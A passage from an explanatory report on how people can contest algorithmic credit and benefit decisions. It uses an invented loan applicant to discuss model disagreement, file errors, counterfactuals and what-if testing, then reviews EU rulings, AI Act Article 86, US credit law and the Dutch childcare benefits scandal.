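Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about an applicant. If the bank retrains its model with different arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start, it will get models that are about as accurate overall but make different decisions about some people.

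Suppose the bank trains 100 models in this way, and 40 of them would approve Lena. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general,

P(a random model is wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

The inequality describes the process that produced the model, before anyone knew which model it would be, so it doesn't mean that Lena's refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. We already know that the bank's model refused her, so if refusal is the right answer, the model made no mistake. Agreement between the models wouldn't prove much either, because they all learned from the same data and could share the same error.

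Disagreement between models therefore seems a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it. Models often disagree because a case is borderline. If the bank reversed every refusal on which its models disagreed, it would in effect lower its threshold and take more risk than it had chosen to. Still, Lena could reasonably object to a refusal that depended on a random number.

### When the file is wrong

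An applicant's file can be out of date, list the same debt twice or include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. Suppose Lena's file still shows a debt she has paid off. She proves this, the bank reruns the model on the corrected file, and the estimate rises from 74% to 83%. The bank then has to approve her or explain why it trusts the model's decisions about other applicants.

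This is probably the most practical of the three kinds of evidence, because both sides can check it. But correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If Lena really has missed payments, and these are a sufficient reason for the refusal, then removing the debt can't get her the loan. Knowing the sufficient reason could save her from pursuing that correction.

Applicants can't correct data they haven't seen. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that banks show applicants their data and give them *what-if access*, which would let them run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice.

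### When the model leaves something out

The model may also lack information that would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information *overruling evidence*. Suppose Lena has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month, but the model considers only her current job. The refusal might be right for people with her recorded features but wrong for those who also have such a contract. Similarly, a student could produce early drafts of an essay that a program has flagged as cheating.

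Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that we should base beliefs on all available evidence. They prove that if the bank has the best possible model for whatever information it uses, adding more information never increases the expected number of mistakes. But this assumes that the bank gets the extra information about everyone. Applicants choose what to submit, and Lena is more likely to mention her new job than an expensive divorce. The bank also has no model that includes the contract, so she has to persuade someone that it makes enough of a difference. An articulate applicant may do better at this than an equally reliable one who writes badly.

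Lena depends on the bank for all three kinds of evidence, though not to the same extent.

| Evidence | What Lena can provide | What she needs from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Models that disagree | Nothing | The decisions of the other models |
| Errors in the file | Proof of the correct values | The file and a new run of the model |
| Missing information | The information | Someone with the authority to consider it |

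Only the bank can produce the evidence about other models, and it could make disagreement look rare by training very similar models. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend sampling the models at random, without looking at the applicant's details, but Lena would need an auditor to confirm that the bank had done this.

### Can a counterfactual reveal discrimination?

*Let Me Take Over* argues that anyone defending a contested decision has to show that the decision was both correct and permissible. Suppose the bank refused Lena a loan but would have approved a man with identical finances. Huang and Grote think this counterfactual could be enough by itself to challenge the refusal. It would be a good reason to object even if Lena's chance of repayment really was below the threshold.

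A counterfactual is sometimes only part of what a person needs to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after a personality test. It would help Behm to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. But Behm would also have to show that the illness caused the poor result and didn't affect performance at work.

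It is also hard to ensure that people get the counterfactual they need. Many different changes would have led to Lena's approval, and the bank could mention the one that embarrassed it least. For recourse, she needs to know what she can change. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't change, such as her sex or ethnicity, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Testing those characteristics separately could also miss discrimination, because the bank might have approved a white man but neither a white woman nor a man of Lena's ethnicity. With n characteristics that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

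Counterfactuals are less helpful with other kinds of error. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if the patient ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. To argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply, the patient would need to know quite a lot about nutrition and blood disorders. Even then the argument wouldn't be conclusive, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction could be right even if the model's reason for it is wrong.

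A counterfactual will reveal a mistake in the file only by luck. Suppose the bank has overstated Lena's debts relative to her income. She will discover the mistake if the bank tells her that a debt-to-income ratio below 40% would have led to approval and she knows that hers is 30%, but not if it tells her to borrow 1,382. Showing her the file would be much simpler.

### Letting applicants test the model

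Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals. Lena could ask what would have happened if she had been a man, or older, or had lived elsewhere. This lets her use what she knows about her own life and makes it harder for the bank to choose an explanation that suits it. But she may not know which facts matter, just as a patient with a headache may not know which habits to mention to a doctor. Huang and Grote therefore also suggest giving people access to case workers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes.

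*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes such a scheme in more detail. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. In an invented example, an employer's system gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing the year of graduation from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The result wouldn't automatically reverse the rejection, but the employer would have to explain why the date should matter.

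Fifty tests are enough to try every combination of five two-valued characteristics, which takes 31 tests, but not six, which takes 63. Stewart expects a standard set of 10 to 15 tests to cover the usual protected characteristics, which would leave the rest for applicants to check their own suspicions. A limit is necessary because people could use unlimited tests to copy the model or infer private information from it. The bank could also cheat by making the model behave better in tests than in real decisions, so Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests.

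Huang and Grote acknowledge that their proposal would be expensive and could expose trade secrets. People could also use what they learn to manipulate their next application, and those already well off may be best able to do so. Some critics think it is unfair to demand more openness from a model than from a human loan officer. Stewart replies that a court can at least question a human, but can examine a model only by testing it. Both proposals are still only designs.

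### Building a challenge into the system

A system could also let people challenge a decision by appealing to explicit rules, or norms. Algocate, an interactive tool that Henin and Le Métayer proposed in 2021, uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. For instance, Lena might appeal to a norm that the bank should not refuse a smaller loan if it would approve a larger one on the same terms. The bank might reply with a norm about missed payments, and the system would need a ranking of the two. Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea of using norms but think the tool would be hard to apply. Someone has to write out all the norms in formal logic and rank the arguments by strength, and a bank that could do this might not need a learned model.

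Yin and colleagues, whose film recommender appeared earlier, let people change each argument's weight, which is how much it counts. They define the *contestability problem* as finding weights that give a conclusion a desired score. Suppose the claim that Lena should get the loan starts at 0.5. Her steady income supports it with a strength of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5, and her short credit history attacks it with a strength of 0.7 and a weight of 1. Multiplying strength by weight gives 0.3 for the claim and 0.7 against it. The balance is −0.4, so the score falls to 0.3 under the rule in the film example.

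The highest possible score is 0.8, when income has a weight of 1 and credit history a weight of 0. The lowest is 0.15, when the weights are reversed. Yin and colleagues prove that every score in between is also possible. To find suitable weights, their algorithm measures how sensitive the score is to each weight, adjusts them all slightly and repeats. Here the sensitivities are 0.30 for income and −0.35 for credit history, so a small change in the weight of credit history changes the score slightly more than the same change in the weight of income. If the bank requires a score of 0.6, Lena could reach it with a weight of 1 for income and about 0.57 for credit history.

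The algorithm found suitable weights for every randomly generated graph that resembled a recommender system, usually in a fraction of a second. But the target was always halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores, and scores near those limits might be harder to reach.

A bigger problem is that finding weights that produce a score doesn't show that the score is right. Film viewers can set the weights however they like, because the recommendation is supposed to match their taste. But Lena's wish for a loan isn't a reason to ignore her credit history, and a bank could use the same algorithm to find weights that support a refusal. Both sides can use the method to see which weights they would have to argue about, but they need other evidence to settle the argument.

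Alfrink and colleagues argue more broadly that people should be able to challenge a system during its design as well as after it makes a decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises their framework of five system features and six practices for developers. The features are safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to control decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. According to a poster by Alfrink (2022), the practices include oversight by a trusted third party and learning from appeals and corrections once the system is in use. For example, if several applicants won the same argument about loan amounts, the bank should fix the model as well as their files. But *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody had validated the framework and that it gave practitioners few examples to follow.

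Governments have much more experience handling complaints about human decisions than about algorithmic ones. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) recommends Australian administrative law as a model, since officials and courts there have refined it over 40 years. There was little agreement at the time about what a similar process for algorithms should include, so *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework.

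### What the bank would have to provide

Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail. People may get no explanation, have no evidence with which to test it, have nowhere to take the evidence, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win without getting anything corrected. Together with the other proposals, this suggests that Lena's bank would need the following:

- **Records.** The bank has to keep her inputs, the result and the version of the model that produced it. Stewart suggests three years. If the bank has replaced the model, a new test won't show why the old one refused her.
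- **Access.** She needs to see her file and run a limited number of tests, with expert help if necessary.
- **A way to add evidence.** The bank must accept information that the model can't use, such as the contract for her new job.
- **A reviewer who can overturn the refusal.** Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for a "credible second look", meaning an impartial reconsideration with a deadline. Someone who can only run the same model again on the same file doesn't provide one.
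- **A published standard.** Lena should know what would count as a successful challenge, and which side has to prove what.
- **A remedy.** The bank has to be able to reverse the refusal and correct its records. It also has to act quickly, because a late approval is worth little if she needed the money to buy a flat that has since gone to someone else.

Some of these would be useful even without a complicated model. A bank could show applicants their files and let a senior employee reverse mistakes even if its staff assessed loans by hand. What-if tests and comparisons between models are more specialised, and a bank might reasonably offer them only for large loans.

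### Do people win when they can see the evidence?

The main field evidence is Stewart's study of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Stewart counted a dispute as a success if the people challenging the system won in court, received a settlement of at least $50,000, or obtained an injunction or a formal finding from a regulator.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
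|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 93% of those with some access succeeded, compared with 9% of those with none. All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms that the law protected from liability, so evidence doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the complaint. Explanations seemed to make little difference. People with access won 34 of the 36 cases in which they had received a detailed explanation and 33 of the 35 in which they had received none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access failed.

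The gap greatly overstates how much access would help someone like Lena. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order the disclosure of evidence. The sample also includes regulators' settlements and formal findings, which are successes by definition. Government agencies and well-funded groups brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases with access, and they might have done well without it. One researcher did all the coding, and in borderline cases counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim. That makes the result partly circular, since people with specific claims are more likely to win. Stewart accepts that the study can't show that access causes success, and argues that people should have access as a matter of fairness.

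Lena's dispute would probably never reach a court. A bank could learn more by giving a random half of its refused applicants their files and a way to test the model, then counting how many refusals its reviewers reversed in each group. It could also check how many of the successful challengers repaid their loans, which it never finds out about the people it turns away.

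## What does the law require, and who must answer for the decision?

A dispute as small as Lena's has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. An Austrian phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the firm told her nothing more, and the argument over what it had to disclose led to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

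The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide this information.

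### A misleading explanation

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna noticed that this information couldn't be complete, because the assessment sent to the phone company had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the firm rates CK from 0 to 100 on three facts, and the phone company refuses anyone with a total below 50.

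| Fact | CK's rating | Actual weight | Actual points | Points with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 0.2 | 16 | 26.7 |
| Postcode | 70 | 0.2 | 14 | 23.3 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Total | | | 42 | 56.7 |

With equal weights, CK would get her contract. An explanation based on equal weights would mention all three facts and add up correctly, but it would not show her why the company had refused her.

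### What the Court required

The Vienna court's appointed expert thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

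The CJEU instead held that the firm must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she probably couldn't understand either. The explanation is mainly meant to let her contest the decision, and she can't do that without understanding the reasons for it. A firm may still add the formula for anyone who wants it, but it can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated.

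The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, a rating of 34 for time at her address would have brought CK to 50.4 points. A perfect rating for age would have brought her only to 46, and one for postcode only to 48. These statements are easy to follow and show that the weights aren't equal. But the firm could also truthfully say that she would have passed with perfect ratings for both age and postcode, and she would learn much less from that. The judgment separately requires that she be able to understand which of her data the firm used, so one convenient counterfactual probably wouldn't be enough.

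### How does this compare with soundness and completeness?

The words "actually applied" in effect require descriptive soundness. The firm's claim about equal weighting may have been false, or it may have been true of the calculation behind the score it showed CK but not of the one behind the decision to refuse her. The Court covered both possibilities by requiring the firm to explain how it obtained the actual result.

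The Court's version of completeness is weaker. CK is entitled to all the relevant information about the procedure and principles, but not to everything the system did, and what is relevant depends on what she needs to object. "Mainly because you moved recently" would be a sound explanation of the invented score, but it would leave out the postcode, which matters if she suspects that the firm is using it as a stand-in for ethnicity. The standard is close to the advice of Kulesza and colleagues to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm people. Where those aims conflict, the judgment leaves some room to omit detail for clarity, but the explanation must still be true.

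It is less clear how CK would find out that an explanation is untrue. She noticed this one only because it contradicted the refusal. She has a separate right to check her own data, but the Court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her other people's scores. Without something similar, she might never notice a false explanation that sounded plausible.

The right to an explanation also doesn't require the firm to show that people who have just moved are worse at paying their phone bills. CK would have to raise that issue herself when she contested the decision.

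### Who gets to see a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal one. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A firm that wants to withhold a trade secret or another person's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

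This is a sensible compromise because an authority can examine the information without publishing it. It also lets somebody other than the firm check the explanation, but only if the authority has the expertise. The Vienna court had to hire an expert even to work out what it should ask for.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Dun & Bradstreet supplied the score, but the phone company refused CK the contract. If only the refusal counted as a decision, Dun & Bradstreet might have had no duty to explain.

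The Court had dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), and had paused CK's case until that one was decided. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank used it to decide on a loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that treating the score as mere preparation for the decision would leave a gap in the law. The applicant might be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, even though only the agency could give one. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

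No fixed refusal rate determines whether a bank draws strongly on a credit score. A bank that refuses 98% of people with poor scores clearly does, but the answer is less clear for a bank whose staff look at payslips and approve a third of these applicants. The more real judgement the staff exercise, the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation under Article 22, even though the score may still have decided their case.

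### Decisions with a person in the loop

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of many of these mixed decisions. The current text is in *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of an AI system for one of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Annex III also includes critical infrastructure, but the right doesn't cover it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

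Article 86 seems to require an explanation of both the system and the decision, but most research on explanation leaves out the decision. Suppose a bank employee sees a score of 42, reads the applicant's payslips and refuses the loan. Even a complete and faithful explanation of the scoring model wouldn't tell the applicant whether the employee had relied on the score or the payslips, so it would be an incomplete explanation of the decision. No ruling has yet settled how much the bank must say about its employee's reasoning.

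The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this rule and because it covers only high-risk systems. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the reasoning in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, and that an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons by a deadline when they refuse to explain one. These are proposals for official guidelines, not existing duties.

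### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date but postponed other parts of the Act. It moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new timetable does not postpone it.

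But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A bank could plausibly argue that until this rule applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. An applicant could just as plausibly reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have said so if they had wanted to delay the right.

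The amended Article 111 also favours the bank. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use, and an unchanged one could stay exempt after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The recital on this exemption is mainly about sparing manufacturers new certification, so a court might decide that the exemption was never meant to remove an individual's right to an explanation. For now, someone refused credit because of a score would be wise to rely on the GDPR where possible.

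The delay also affects whether people know to ask. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is in Section 3, so it has also been postponed to December 2027.

### Is the GDPR about to change?

The GDPR articles in CK's case had not changed by November 2026, but the European Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate set of amendments. The member states' first draft in March appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks would begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

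The proposal could still affect explanations, because people obtain them through requests for access to their data. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that an organisation could treat requests as excessive if it could show "an abusive intention", such as a stream of near-identical requests sent solely to cause harm. One request about a refused contract should be safe. A campaign encouraging thousands of applicants to send the same letter might be more open to dispute, although the firm's example concerns repeated requests from one person.

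### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons must be the principal ones and must be factors the lender actually used. In 2022 and 2023, the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance stressing that lenders using complex algorithms must still meet these requirements, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation and doesn't depend on that guidance.

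The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to select reasons from a scoring system. One method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those averages were 14 points for age, 12 for postcode and 25 for time at their address. CK's 16 for age and 14 for postcode are above average, but her 12 for time at her address is 13 points below. A lender using this method would give her time at her address as the reason. It could instead compare her with all applicants, which might produce different reasons.

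This notice would be sound but deliberately incomplete. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets the lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the time was too short or too long. CK would learn the main reason quickly and without going to court, but not how much it counted, what else the lender had considered or what would have changed the result. Under the EU standard she could get a fuller account of the algorithm, but she would have to know that she could ask for it, whereas the American notice would arrive without a request.

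The two systems also differ in where they send people for an explanation. When an American lender relies on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to state that the reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. After the SCHUFA ruling, a European agency whose scores settle most applications can't disclaim the decision in this way.

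### Who answers for a recommendation?

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The controller, including a scoring agency if a lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

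None of these laws makes an employee personally answerable to the applicant, and they contain little about who should pay for a bad decision. The GDPR separately provides a right to compensation from organisations that break its rules. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product and can make a developer liable when a defect causes injury, damaged property or lost data, but it doesn't cover a refused loan.

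It seems fair for each party to answer for what it could have known and changed. In the invented phone case, the scoring firm should have to defend the weights it chose. The phone company should have to defend its decision to refuse everyone below 50 points and offer no appeal. A shop assistant who had seen CK's bank statements and could overrule the score would be responsible for ignoring them.

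When responsibility is divided, each party can blame the others. An applicant needs one organisation that has to respond, and the deployer is usually the best choice because it selected the system, benefits from it and can reverse the decision. However, the deployer may not know how the system works. The AI Act will require developers to give deployers information about high-risk systems, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a bank that buys a scoring model should insist that the contract require this information, because the bank needs it to explain refusals.

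Blaming the individual decision maker is hardest to justify when they see only a score and have a minute to act. The experiments in an earlier section showed that people often follow wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation. An employee who approves every recommendation adds no judgement, but their signature can make an automated decision look like a human one. A doctor with time, evidence and the authority to disagree, however, can reasonably be expected to defend the choice to others.

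### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when nobody in this chain knows the reasons for a decision. During the 2010s, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as benefit cheats. Many had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

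From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International investigated the system in 2021 and found that staff who had to review a high-risk application received no information about why the model had selected it. A person therefore reviewed the application but couldn't tell whether the model had flagged it because the claim was suspicious or only because the applicant wasn't a Dutch citizen. An official who looks for something wrong because of an unexplained warning may well find a minor error, such as a missing signature.

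The parents had even less information. Many couldn't find out what they had allegedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that were largely blacked out. Parents couldn't supply a missing signature if they didn't know it was missing, or object to the model's use of nationality if they didn't know about the model. Court appeals often failed as well.

Better explanations would have made the pattern visible much sooner, both to the officials who saw the warnings and to lawyers comparing different families' cases, but they wouldn't have prevented all of this. The model only selected people for checks, and some families came under suspicion through fraud investigations led by officials. The demands for full repayment came from a harsh interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parent given a sound and complete explanation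 of a missing signature could still have owed the whole sum.

Current rights would only partly help these parents. A warning that leads to a human check may not count as an automated decision under the GDPR, because the official might not draw strongly on it. Article 86 fits better because the official's decision began with the model's output, but its effect is uncertain until at least December 2027, and an existing system for public authorities may have until August 2030 to comply. The parents would also have to ask for an explanation, and most of them didn't know a model had been used.
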